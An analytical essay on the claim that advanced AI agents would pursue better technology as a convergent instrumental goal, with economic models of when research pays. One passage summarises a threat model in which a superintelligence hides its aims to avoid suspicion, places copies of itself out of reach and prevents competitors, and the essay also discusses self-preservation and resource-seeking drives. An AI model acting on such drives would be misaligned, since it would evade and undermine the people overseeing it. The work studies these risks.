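# Technological perfection as a convergent goal of advanced AI

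## The claim that almost any goal favours better technology

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "technological perfection" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) for the goal of finding more efficient ways to turn resources into valued results. He expected very capable agents to share this goal whatever else they wanted. His argument distinguishes final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because they help it reach something else. Bostrom calls an instrumental goal convergent if it would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His example is filing a tax return, which people with very different ambitions all do because failing to file brings trouble that would get in the way of nearly anything they want to do.

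Bostrom was thinking mainly of a superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. In his view, intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a superintelligence might care only about the decimals of pi or the number of sand grains on the island of Boracay. An observer could therefore infer very little about such a system's final goals from its intelligence. The observer can still identify convergent goals, the intermediate steps that would serve most final goals, and expect a capable agent to pursue them. This prediction can be more confident for a more intelligent agent, which is more likely to see what serves its ends. Bostrom lists five convergent goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, improving one's own thinking, getting better technology and getting more resources.

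### Omohundro's drives

Steve Omohundro made this argument before Bostrom named it. Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on self-improving AI, presented it in San Francisco in September 2007, in a talk published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He started from the physical fact that any task, whether computing or building, takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do useful work). An agent with more of these can better achieve almost any goal.

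Omohundro also argued that AI systems would manage their resources sensibly, however engineers built them, because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in a circle and burn fuel for nothing. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has an incentive to remove every flaw of this kind. Theorems that go back to the mathematician John von Neumann show that an agent without such flaws acts as if it maximised expected utility, which means scoring each possible outcome by how much it values that outcome, weighting the scores by their probability, and picking the action with the highest total. Such an AI in effect uses resources to bring about whatever it scores highly.

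From this Omohundro derived four tendencies, which he called drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. In his account, three of them lead to better technology. Efficiency leads to better algorithms and data compression and, once a system can alter its hardware, to atomically precise structures; he expected pressure to develop nanotechnology even if nobody had it yet. Acquisition leads to fusion reactors and space travel. His example was a machine built to play chess that ends up seeking a spaceship, because most matter and energy is beyond Earth. The abstract of his 2007 paper *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* lists new devices and processes, along with new concepts and theorems, as results of creativity.

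The economic core of the argument is the efficiency drive. In a talk of March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro observed that a system which improves its algorithms performs better from then on. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the agent has to discover and install an improvement only once but benefits for the rest of its life, so it does best to improve early. This is sound as far as it goes, but an improvement can take a very large amount of resources, and the system may have little time left to benefit from it. Omohundro's resource balance principle also implies a limit. Under this principle, an agent divides resources among its parts so that a little more would bring the same gain in any of them. Research uses resources too, so an agent that followed the principle would stop doing research once another hour of it brought less than an hour spent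 directly on the goal.

Omohundro's "drives" are easier to resist than the word suggests. He defines them in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) as tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted", and in the San Francisco talk he allowed that a system's top-level goals can override them, at an economic cost. Bostrom, who credits Omohundro with the pioneering papers on the subject, avoids the word because it suggests an inner tug that willpower sometimes overcomes. People can pursue a goal without feeling such a tug, as they do when they file tax returns.

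### Bostrom's definition and the handloom weavers

Bostrom gives technology its own heading and describes seeking better technology, at its simplest, as seeking "more efficient ways of transforming some given set of inputs into valued outputs". A software agent, for example, might value faster algorithms because they let it think more quickly on its existing hardware. An agent whose goals involve building things might value engineering methods that produce a wider range of structures, more quickly and reliably, from fewer or cheaper materials and with less energy. This second example goes slightly beyond the definition, since a method that makes a wider range of structures adds new outputs as well as producing existing ones more efficiently.

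The examples also overlap with other goals on Bostrom's list. Faster algorithms, for instance, improve an agent's thinking. Bostrom notes that technology and resources are useful for much the same reason: both help an agent build things. Each also makes the other more valuable. Better technology lets an agent use matter and energy it could not use before, and makes it easier to obtain more. The more matter and energy an agent has, the more it gains from each improvement in efficiency.

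He weighs these benefits against the effort and resources the agent needs to get the technology, learn to use it and fit it in with the technologies it already has. An improvement that looks large in testing can bring a much smaller net benefit, or none, once all of this is counted.

Bostrom adds that whether a technology counts as better depends on the social setting in which people use it and on the final values of the agent assessing it. His example is the Luddites, the English textile workers who resisted new machinery in the early nineteenth century. Mechanised looms made cloth production more efficient, but Bostrom thinks the handloom weavers may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them, since they expected the looms to make their skills obsolete. To the weavers, a power loom was an efficient way of producing something that other people valued.

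With this condition, the weavers are no longer a counterexample. But if "better" means "better for this agent's goals, after counting all the drawbacks", then the claim is true almost by definition, and nothing follows from it about laboratories or machines. To make the claim informative, someone has to show that particular technologies, such as cheaper energy or more precise manufacturing, would meet the condition for agents with very different goals.

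### An agent without rivals

Bostrom takes his examples of such technologies from the case of a singleton, where the weavers' difficulty disappears. A singleton is an agent with no significant rivals, able to set global policy alone. It could be a world government or a superintelligence that nobody could oppose. Bostrom introduced the term in *What is a singleton?* (2006), where he acknowledged that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

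Bostrom claims only that agents in general "may often" have reasons to seek better technology. He goes further for a superintelligent singleton, which, it seems to him, would have reason to perfect the technologies that help it shape the world as it prefers. The weavers' case suggests why this claim can be stronger. The looms were a problem for the weavers because other people owned them and decided how to use them, and a singleton has no such people to fear.

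Bostrom's first example is the von Neumann probe, a proposed spacecraft that repairs itself and builds copies of itself from material it finds. His other example is molecular nanotechnology, proposed manufacturing that places atoms or molecules one by one under programmed control. Because a successful probe can multiply, an agent would need to build only one to gain access, in time, to a large part of the observable universe, provided no one else lives there. With so little to build, even small benefits would justify the launch, so Bostrom argues that agents with a very wide range of final goals would have reason to make one. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the extra matter and energy to run computers that work out better plans for the planet, or to build defences around it.

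He hedges all of these claims, writing that the singleton would "probably" want probes and that nanotechnology "seems potentially very useful" unless a more capable way of making things replaces it. He also says one can predict that an agent would pursue its convergent goals, but that the particular actions it would choose are much harder to foresee. He thinks strategy complicates the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands when several powerful agents exist, or when one agent is unsure whether it has rivals.

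Even for a singleton there are exceptions. In a footnote Bostrom turns the question round and gives five reasons why a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped:

- It foresees no use for the technology.
- Development would cost too much for what it would bring. This could happen because the technology will never suit any of the singleton's ends, or because the singleton has a very high discount rate, meaning that it values later results much less than present ones.
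- One of its final values requires it to stay away from that line of development.
- It is unsure that it will remain stable. A world government might avoid technologies that would help rebels, or easily made weapons of mass destruction that could wreak havoc if the government fell apart.
- It has made a binding commitment not to develop the technology, and the commitment still holds after it has become inconvenient.

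A singleton's lack of rivals would remove some obstacles to developing technology, but he adds that it would also remove some present reasons for doing so, such as the need to keep up in an arms race that nobody wanted.

Of the five, the worry about stability may apply most widely. Molecular nanotechnology would be a general method of making things, including weapons. A singleton that feared its own break-up might therefore hesitate to develop it, even though Bostrom offers it as useful for an extremely wide range of goals. Discounting may discourage technological development less than it seems to, at least for an agent already expanding through space, because it shrinks future costs along with future gains, as Bostrom argues in the next footnote.

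### From usefulness to pursuit

Chapter 7 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) repeats this discussion of technology almost word for word. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, compares convergent goals to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls good tricks in evolution, which are solutions such as eyesight that are useful in nearly all environments and that unrelated species have evolved repeatedly. Bostrom's paper also gives an example of a useful trait that stops being worth keeping. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, because the brain it needed to find its way is no longer useful enough to justify the upkeep.

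The sea squirt example shows a step in the convergence thesis that is easy to miss. Bostrom writes that attaining certain goals would raise an agent's chances of success for many final goals in many situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Applied to technology, this makes two claims. The usefulness claim is that better technology would help most agents reach their goals. The pursuit claim, which is stronger, is that most agents would spend time and resources to get it. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes the usual argument about power in the same form, moving with a "hence" from agents finding power useful to agents pursuing it.

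A technology's usefulness gives an agent reason to pursue it only if three conditions hold. Suppose atomically precise computer chips would let Omohundro's chess machine win more games.

- **The gain must exceed the cost.** If the owners mean to retire the machine after one tournament, chips that take ten years to develop will win it nothing.
- **The technology must be attainable.** A machine that runs on a rented server, with no laboratory and nobody willing to work for it, cannot make the chips however many games they would win.
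- **No cheaper means may exist.** If the machine can rent a second server, or win as many extra games by studying its opponents, it has reason to do that first.

Better technology would still be useful in all of these cases, because the chips would help a machine that had them. But Danaher writes in his summary for IEET that an agent may not be inclined towards technological perfection if it can reach its goals by a less efficient method with significant savings. Bostrom similarly notes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. Greater ability could strengthen or weaken an agent's reason to pursue better technology. A superintelligence could presumably do research with fewer resources and make things that lesser agents could not, but it would also be better at finding substitutes that require fewer resources.

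An agent with a modest final goal might still have reason to seek better technology. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to test repeatedly whether it had really succeeded. Better measuring instruments would presumably help too. But he adds the condition that no alternative action has a higher expected utility, so the drawbacks of further testing and the agent's other options still matter.

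Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, counts a kind of strategy as convergent if the best policies for most simply describable goals are likely to fall within it. A best policy already takes into account the drawbacks of each action and the agent's other options, so this definition requires comparing technology with the alternatives before calling it convergent. Whether the goals on Bostrom's list meet this definition is disputed. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Convergence?* that an agent with random desires has no better than even odds of making choices that promote technological innovation.

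In *Instrumental Convergence*, published in 2025 on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that they expect a superintelligence to want to push its technology to the limits of what is physically possible. Their reasons are close to Omohundro's. Better technology would help the system solve its other problems and gather resources for its other preferences. One of its early goals would likely be to build research infrastructure that let it invent much faster than people do, and it would favour technologies that it could deploy quickly and soon run without human help. They expect some of this to come later, because the system would first have to avoid arousing suspicion, place copies of itself out of reach and prevent the creation of competitors.

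Yudkowsky and Soares stress the word "almost" in "almost any goal" because they accept that an AI could care deeply about people. Unlike Bostrom, they do not list the drawbacks of seeking better technology there. They do say that, other things being equal, a superintelligence would prefer a plan that takes a week to one that takes a century, because less can go wrong in a week. That preference favours inventions that can be developed quickly over those that take longer.

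They compare agents to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel. The comparison fits energy and materials better than research, because a car with an empty tank can't move, whereas an agent with mediocre technology can often still achieve its goal. Seeking better technology is more like trading in a working car for one that burns less fuel, and whether that saves money depends on the price of the new car and how far the driver still has to go.

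## When research repays its cost

Research is an investment, much like buying the more economical car, except that it can also fail.

### A single invention

Suppose an agent has N identical tasks to do, and each costs c₀ by present methods. Research costing R has a probability p of bringing the cost of each task down to c₁. The expected saving is the probability of success times the number of tasks times the saving on each, so the research pays when

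pN(c₀ − c₁) > R

R includes the cost of adopting the technology as well as the research itself.

Suppose making a paperclip takes one unit of energy, and research that uses a million units has an even chance of halving that amount. For Bostrom's agent that wants only 32 paperclips, the research would save an expected 8 units in production. For an agent that wants a billion, the expected saving is 250 million units, or 250 times the energy used by the research, and the research would be worthwhile at any chance of success better than one in 500. At even odds, it breaks even at four million paperclips.

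The inequality does not depend on what the tasks are for. If vaccine doses cost as much to make as paperclips and research could cut both costs equally, an agent that wanted a billion doses would have the same reason to do research as one that wanted a billion paperclips. In this sense, better technology is a convergent goal. But the final goal affects N, and an agent whose N is small enough has no reason to do the research, however intelligent it is.

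Many goals have no fixed target. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will use all its energy either way, so research is worthwhile if it increases the expected number of paperclips. If the research has an even chance of halving the energy needed per paperclip, each remaining unit of energy will make, on average, one and a half times as many paperclips as before. The agent therefore gains if the research uses less than a third of its energy, which can be a very large amount if the agent has a very large energy budget.

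The inequality doesn't apply to tasks that no present method can do, such as fetching something from another star system. For those, the agent has to weigh R against the full value of succeeding. Where it does apply, each successful invention leaves less for the next one to save. Once a paperclip takes a thousandth of a unit to make, the whole order of a billion takes a million units, so spending another million on research would bring no net saving even if paperclips then took nothing to make.

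### Research first, then production

For some agents the scarce resource is time. Consider an agent that puts its whole capacity into research for t years and then into production until a deadline T. Write A(t) for its productivity, meaning what it can make in a year after t years of research, and let this start at 1. By the deadline it will have made

(T − t) × A(t)

Another year of research raises productivity for the whole production period, but shortens that period by a year. When T − t years remain, a year is a fraction 1/(T − t) of the remaining time. The agent should therefore continue while productivity grows by a larger fraction than that each year, and stop when

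growth rate of A = 1/(T − t)

The same condition follows from setting the derivative of (T − t)A(t) to zero.

If productivity grows steadily at 10% a year, the condition holds when ten years remain. An agent with a century spends the first 90 years on research and produces nothing. It then produces for ten years at about 8,100 times its original rate, ending up with about 810 times what it would have made without research. An agent with five years does no research, because the first year would take a fifth of its time and raise productivity by only a tenth. The gain is small just above the ten-year threshold. With eleven years, the best plan is one year of research, which raises total output by about half a percent.

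These results depend heavily on compound growth. If each year of research instead adds the same fixed amount, so that A(t) = 1 + 0.1t, productivity still rises by 10% in the first year but by only about 5% in the tenth. With a century available, the agent stops research at year 45, when its productivity is 5.5, and makes about three times what it would have made without research. The ten-year threshold doesn't change, since it depends only on the initial growth rate. When the agent has more time than that, how much research it does depends on whether the growth rate holds steady.

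### Agents without a deadline

An agent with no deadline may still care less about later results than earlier ones, discounting future output at a rate r. If it does research until year t and then produces forever at the rate A(t), the present value of its output is A(t)e^(−rt)/r. This value is highest when the growth rate of A has fallen to r, so the agent should stop research then.

The rule also covers an agent that does not discount the future but faces a constant risk of destruction. If it has a 1% chance each year of being shut down, its later output is less likely to happen, so it should stop investing in technology at the same point as a safe agent with a 1% discount rate. Agents that expect to survive therefore have more reason to invest in technology than agents that don't, which links this goal to self-preservation, another goal on Bostrom's list.

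If growth stays above r for ever, an agent that follows the rule will wait for ever and make nothing. With steady growth of 10% and a discount rate of 5%, for example, each extra year of waiting raises the result's present value by about 5%. The philosopher John Pollock described this difficulty in *Noûs* in 1983, in a puzzle that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. A bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving for ever. Whenever its owner drinks it, waiting longer would have been better, but never drinking it is worse than drinking it on any date.

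In *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, Barrett and Arntzenius describe a related case in which an agent who takes the most profitable option in each of an infinite series of transactions ends up worse off than one who always takes the least profitable. Choosing well at every step does not guarantee a good result when the steps never end. The owner of the wine can avoid the worst outcome by setting a date and keeping to it, though no date is best.

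Physical limits eventually slow the improvement of actual technologies, unlike that of EverBetter Wine. The usual example of long exponential growth is Moore's law, often stated as a doubling of the computing power available at a given price every 18 months. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, compares its limit to a wall that is soft at first and gets harder, and cautiously bets on another 20 years of high but slowing growth. According to *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017), designers have had no reasonable way to add more transistors to a single processor since about 2005, although the number on a chip has kept rising. The paper also cites P. J. Denning and T. G. Lewis's finding that a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, describes such growth better than an exponential one.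 Progress can also slow long before reaching a physical limit if each further gain takes more research effort than the last.

Suppose productivity follows a logistic curve, growing at almost 10% a year at first and leveling off at a thousand times its initial value. Its growth rate at any moment is 10% times the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached, so an agent with a discount rate of 1% stops research when productivity reaches 90% of the ceiling. The table compares this with the earlier case of fixed yearly additions.

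| Discount rate | Years of research, fixed additions | Years of research, ceiling of 1,000 | Share of ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 10 | 69 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 91 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 115 | 99% |

With fixed additions, an agent with a 0.1% discount rate does research for 980 years longer than one with a 5% rate and becomes fifty times as productive. With a ceiling, it does research for only 46 years longer and becomes twice as productive. A limit on what technology can do therefore makes patient agents more alike, and the most patient of them come close to "perfection". The limit makes no difference to agents whose discount rate exceeds the initial growth rate, since they never start research.

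### Research alongside production

Most organisations do research and production at the same time. If growth is proportional to the share of capacity that goes into research, being able to do both at once doesn't alone change the best plan for an agent with a deadline. The agent should do only research and then only production, switching on the same date as if it could do only one at a time.

The plan changes when research can use only part of the agent's capacity. Suppose a laboratory uses a tenth of that capacity and raises productivity by 10% a year, and enlarging it would not speed up this growth. Another year of research then reduces that year's output by a tenth instead of eliminating it. The agent should keep the laboratory open until one year remains, and over a century it produces about two and a half times as much as the agent that could not do research and production at the same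 time. The agent with five years, which previously had no reason to do research, now runs the laboratory for the first four and produces 18% more than it would without it.

This version follows Omohundro's resource balance principle more closely, because the agent continually compares an hour of research with an hour of production. It also makes Pollock's puzzle somewhat less troubling, since an agent that never stopped doing research would still produce something every year. It is also relevant to the objection that technology needs slow experiments. If an experiment takes a year mainly because a material has to age or a crop has to grow, the agent can use most of its capacity for production in the meantime. Slow experiments reduce what research yields in a given year, but they may also reduce how much production the agent gives up for it.

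### Waiting for other people's progress

In all of these cases the agent pays for its own progress. Sometimes it can wait for someone else's. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, considered astronomers with a fixed budget and a very long calculation to run. They can buy a computer today, or go to the beach and buy a faster one later. (A footnote adds that the paper took two days to write.)

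Let N be the number of months the calculation would take on today's best affordable machine. If computing power doubles every 18 months, astronomers who wait s months finish after

s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

The total time is shortest if the astronomers wait until the calculation would take 18/ln 2 months, or about 26, and then start. If it would already take less than 26 months, starting at once is best. For a calculation of 41.2 months, the best plan is to wait a year, buy a computer and finish 26 months later, which saves 3.25 months. With a 40-month calculation, the astronomers could wait about two years and still finish no later than if they had started immediately.

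Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows by about 3.9% a month. One divided by that rate is 26 months, which corresponds to the ten years in the earlier example. *Simulations* (2012) uses the same formula to advise scientists on when not to compute, but cautions that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

The astronomers lose only time by waiting, because chip makers do the research and other customers pay for it. A reader of Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, pointed out that if everyone followed this advice, sales would collapse, and so would the progress they fund. In 1982 he had run a calculation for a year on a $100,000 machine, and his $400 home computer could later have done it in under two hours. But he thought writing and testing the program had taught him things he would not have learned by waiting. A singleton has no independent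 chip industry to wait for, so if it wants faster computers, it has to use some of its own resources to develop them, and the earlier stopping rules apply.

In *Interstellar Travel* (2006), the researcher Andrew Kennedy calculates when to leave for another star. He describes an "incentive trap" in which people may keep putting off a voyage because they expect a later, faster ship to overtake them. His example is a journey of six light years to Barnard's Star. It would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second, about ten times the speed at which the New Horizons probe was due to cross Pluto's orbit. In a passage quoted by the website Centauri Dreams, he supposes that achievable speed doubles every hundred years. Travellers who wait 690 years could then make the trip in 100 years, arriving 790 years from now.

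The best departure date comes slightly earlier. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's result for growth of 1.4% a year, which is to wait about 635 years and then travel for 145, arriving after 780. (This matches a doubling of speed every century if the 1.4% refers to energy, because a ship's speed rises only with the square root of its energy.) Being somewhat wrong about the date makes little difference. By the same formula, leaving a century too early would delay arrival by nearly 50 years and leaving a century too late would delay it by less than 30, while leaving today would delay it by more than 11,000.

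Kennedy concludes that waiting indefinitely is irrational, because after a certain date, leaving later means arriving later. He also thinks a single discovery is unlikely to improve travel enough to justify further delay. His argument assumes centuries of steady growth. He considers it quite probable that civilisation has already passed the points at which economic collapse, disease or natural disaster could permanently set it back, but many people would dispute that. If growth stopped early, those who had waited for it would have delayed their departure without getting faster travel.

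The astronomer René Heller reworked the calculation with a much faster rate of progress in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017). He drew a growth curve from a steam locomotive of 1804, which managed about a metre per second, to Voyager 1, which was leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres per second in 2015. Speed grew by 4.72% a year on this curve, doubling every 15 years. If the journey would take 100 years with present technology, waiting 33 years to launch gives the earliest arrival, about 55 years from now. Waiting does not help if the journey would take less than about 22 years. With Kennedy's doubling time of a century, the same formula makes waiting worthwhile only for journeys of more than about 144 years. The right time to launch therefore depends mostly on a growth rate that nobody knows well. Heller does not claim that the historical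 rate will continue, and he notes that speed records have jumped whenever a new kind of vehicle appeared.

A spaceship also shows why exponential growth has to end. Its speed cannot double once it exceeds half the speed of light, and no ship can reach Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away, in less than 4.3 years. Heller allowed for this by letting the ship's energy grow exponentially instead of its speed. Starting from a ship that needed 100 years for the trip, he found that once ships can travel at 19.6% of the speed of light, waiting for a faster one no longer brings an earlier arrival. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) calls the idea that a later probe will always arrive sooner the "incessant obsolescence postulate", and likewise predicts that it will eventually stop being true.

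Competition can make the date of departure more important than these totals suggest. Kennedy (2013) argues that only the first group to arrive can be sure of a return on its investment, and that this will encourage rivalry. Each group would then care about arriving first, even if humanity as a whole would do better with one well-timed ship.

### Agents with cosmic aims

A goal such as filling as much of the universe as possible with paperclips makes N about as large as it can be. It also comes with a kind of deadline, because the expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) defines the affectable universe as everything that a signal or ship leaving now at the speed of light could ever reach. This region has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. About three of them move out of reach every year.

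This is a very small share of the total. A year's delay shrinks the affectable universe by about one part in five billion, a delay of 50 million years by 1%, and a delay of a billion years by about a fifth. After some 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain. The proportions are much the same for ships travelling at 2% to 100% of the speed of light, but they all depend on cosmic expansion continuing to accelerate, as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

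Ord concludes that a civilisation could reasonably wait millions of years if doing so noticeably improved the speed of its ships, its chances of success or what it could achieve in each galaxy. Speed is especially valuable because the volume the ships can reach grows with the cube of their speed. Ships 1% faster would reach about 3% more volume, which by Ord's figures would make up for a delay of about 150 million years.

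An agent that used this loss as its discount rate would be extremely patient, but it might not need to do research for long. On the logistic curve used in the table, it would stop after about 270 years, when only two billionths of the ceiling remained out of reach. If technology has a ceiling and progress towards it is fast, such an agent soon has too little left to gain from further research, despite its patience. It would spend millions of years on research only if progress were extremely slow or the ceiling extremely far away.

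Danger at home could also shorten the wait. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of being destroyed each year it stays home loses, on average, about 5,000 times as much to that risk as to the expansion of space. It therefore has reason to send out some ships early and continue its research at home. Kennedy assumes that voyagers' technology stays as it was when they left, but an AI could radio new designs to its ships, and ships able to build things could use them.

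Ord's civilisation does not value later results less than present ones. An agent that did might seem bound to stop expanding at some point. It discounts future resources exponentially, while the speed of light prevents its territory from growing exponentially for long, so the present value of each new acquisition shrinks towards zero. Bostrom answers in the seventeenth footnote of his paper that the agent discounts the future cost of acquiring those resources too. Suppose that launching a probe costs C and that d years later it brings in resources worth V. For a launch s years from now, the present value of the net gain is

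e^(−rs) × (V × e^(−rd) − C)

The launch date s appears only in the first factor, which shrinks the gain or loss but cannot change its sign. If the launch would be worthwhile today, the same launch will be worthwhile in 100 million years.

This holds only if the launch is the same. Bostrom sets aside the delay between investment and return as a constant factor, but the factor can be enormous. At a discount rate of 1%, a probe that brings its first return after 1,000 years has to bring back about 22,000 times what was invested in it. A self-copying probe might do that. But galaxies are typically millions of light years apart, and no galaxy could return enough to justify a wait of a million years at that rate. An agent with a 1% discount rate might therefore settle its own galaxy star by star and stop at the edge. An agent patient enough to continue would stop only when the expansion of the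 universe made further settlement physically impossible, a limit Bostrom describes in another footnote.

Research differs from launching another probe because the agent spends the resources now, undiscounted, while many of the returns come much later. Bostrom can therefore list a very high discount rate among the reasons for leaving a technology undeveloped and still deny that discounting alone ends expansion. He estimates that, where matter is evenly spread, an expanding agent acquires resources at a rate roughly proportional to the square of the time since its first launch. If that held from the beginning, the first thousand years would account for more than 99% of the present value of everything an agent with a 1% annual discount rate would ever acquire. The prospect of reaching distant galaxies would add almost nothing to the resources it would be willing to spend on research today.

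## What decision-theoretic models say about agents with unknown goals

The calculations above started from a known goal, such as making a billion paperclips or reaching another star. Bostrom's prediction also covers agents whose goals are unknown. Several philosophers and computer scientists have examined such predictions mathematically. They draw an agent's goals at random, assume it pursues them rationally, and work out what it would probably choose.

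### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow applies this method to the goals on Bostrom's list. He represents an agent's desires by giving a number to every way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes more. He draws these numbers at random under three assumptions. First, every outcome has the same average number. Second, each number is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below that average. Third, how much the agent likes one outcome gives no information about how much it likes another.

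Gallow proves that such an agent, choosing between doing research and starting production, is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the research would achieve. This is because every set of desires has an equally probable mirror image, in which whatever the agent liked more than average it likes less than average by the same amount. If one set favours research, the other favours production.

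With three or more acts, the odds can differ. Gallow treats an act as convergent, in a weak sense, if the agent's chance of choosing it from n acts is better than one in n, and he finds three biases that meet this standard. If the random numbers follow a bell curve, the agent tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many situations it tends to keep its present desires, because an agent that keeps them can later pick what it now likes best. It also tends to choose acts that give it more choices later. In his example, an agent sees a different prize each day and can either wait or take the prize and end the game. With ten prizes, the first is the agent's favourite one time in ten, so the agent waits 90% of the time.

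Gallow finds no bias towards technological innovation. Research has unpredictable results, so the tendency to leave less to chance may even make an agent less likely to choose it. Averaging over many possible results pulls an act's expected utility towards the middle, which makes it less likely to be the highest. Suppose an agent can choose between two acts with certain results and a research project that could end in any of 100 equally likely ways. If its desires follow a bell curve, it chooses the research about 25% of the time and each of the other acts about 37% of the time. The figure for research is close to the minimum, since Gallow also proves that every act on a menu of three has at least a 25% chance of being chosen.

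The preference for having more choices later would favour some inventions, but Gallow warns against reading too much into it. An agent with more choices later is not necessarily safer or better equipped. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. More of the possible plans include playing roulette, so an agent with random desires that makes a plan and keeps to it will probably play.

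Gallow also questions the idea that a superintelligence would pursue technology because the costs would be lower for it. He points out that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a good answer when the cost is effort or tedium, which an AI might not mind, but it works less well for energy. If reaching a goal takes energy, then using energy for research is a cost whatever the goal is, and a more capable agent might well need less energy for that research.

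Some goals give an agent no reason to develop technology. One of Gallow's examples is an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology would delay the delivery. Bostrom could accept this, since he claimed only that technology serves a wide range of goals. The equal odds are a more serious challenge because they apply to all possible desires at once.

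Decision-theoretic models of agents with unknown goals depend heavily on the assumption that how much an agent values one outcome is independent of how much it values another. Under that assumption, an agent that loves a world with a billion paperclips could just as easily hate a world with a billion and one. Most goals that people discuss don't fit this assumption. An agent that wants paperclips, cures, or digits of pi will value similar outcomes similarly, and will usually welcome a method that produces more of what it wants.

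### Plans that include research

A reader who commented on a draft of Gallow's paper made a different objection. Two plans can be equally likely to be preferred even if most of the best plans begin with the same step. Suppose a traveller lives on an island with one town, and the mainland has nine. Each of the ten towns is equally likely to be the traveller's favourite, so there is a 90% chance that getting to the favourite requires the ferry. The reader thought improving technology could be like taking the ferry.

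In the reader's example, an agent changes the world by editing a long list of numbers that describes it. At each step, the agent can either raise or lower one number by 0.01 or do research, which increases the size of each later edit to 0.1. Research makes the edits larger but doesn't give the agent more of them to choose from. Raising a number by 0.30 takes 30 steps without research and 4 steps with it, one for the research and three for the larger edits.

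Research wastes time when the change needed is tiny. It can also make a target impossible to hit, because it replaces small edits with large ones. An agent that starts with research can raise a number by 0.30 or 0.40, but never by 0.34. An agent can raise it by 0.34 if it makes four small edits before the research and three large ones after. The table shows the number of steps for several changes.

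| Change wanted | Small edits only | Research first | Research at the best moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | Impossible | 3 |
| 0.06 | 6 | Impossible | 6 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.34 | 34 | Impossible | 8 |

(For a change of 0.06, the agent first lowers the number by 0.04 and then, after the research, raises it by 0.1.)

In a smaller version of the example, the agent can edit a single number for up to ten steps. Without research, it can finish in 21 positions, from 0.10 below the start to 0.10 above it. If it does research at some point, it can finish in any of 141 positions, including all of those 21. Suppose its desires concern only the final position, and each of the 141 is equally likely to be its favourite. Then there is about an 85% chance that it can reach its favourite only by doing research.

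This supports the reader's main point that an agent can have entirely random desires about the result and still be very likely to improve its technology. But the example doesn't support the claim that research would come first. An agent that begins with research can reach only 19 of the 141 positions, so it would usually do better to make some fine adjustments beforehand. If the research added large edits without removing the small ones, the agent could start with research and still reach all 141. But it would then also have more edits to choose from, so Gallow could explain part of the result by the bias towards having more choices.

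The answer changes again if the agent also cares how it reaches the final position. Gallow allows for this because a real agent might, for example, dislike interrupting its calculation of pi. Suppose the agent can move up, move down, wait or research at each step, and repeating the research has no effect. If it values every complete sequence of moves independently, all sequences are equally likely to be its favourite. A quarter begin with research and a quarter with waiting, so research has no advantage as an opening move.

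The disagreement is therefore mostly about which goals to treat as typical. Bostrom's examples are goals about results, which fits the reader's version better. Even then, distance matters, because the count of 141 positions treats large and small changes as equally desirable. An agent nearly satisfied with the world would mostly want changes of about 0.02 and would rarely need research. If the agent valued nearby positions almost equally, however, it would lose little by finishing at 0.30 instead of 0.34, and could do the research straight away.

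The research in this example also takes a single step and never fails. If it took 27 steps, it would save nothing on a change of 0.30.

### Models of resources and power

Other researchers have proved theorems more favourable to convergence, but these concern resources and power.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent in a universe divided into regions. The agent can take actions in each region that use or produce resources, and the resources it has determine which actions it can take next. It values the final state of each region separately and adds up the values. They ask what the agent would do in a region whose state it doesn't care about.

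Their answer depends on the idea of a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that uses some resources but eventually recovers them. Their example is building solar panels, which takes energy at first but returns it later. If a region offers a cheap lunch, and the proceeds would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere, then all of the agent's best plans take resources from that region. They extend this result to agents that do care about the region, provided the gains elsewhere exceed anything the agent could lose there.

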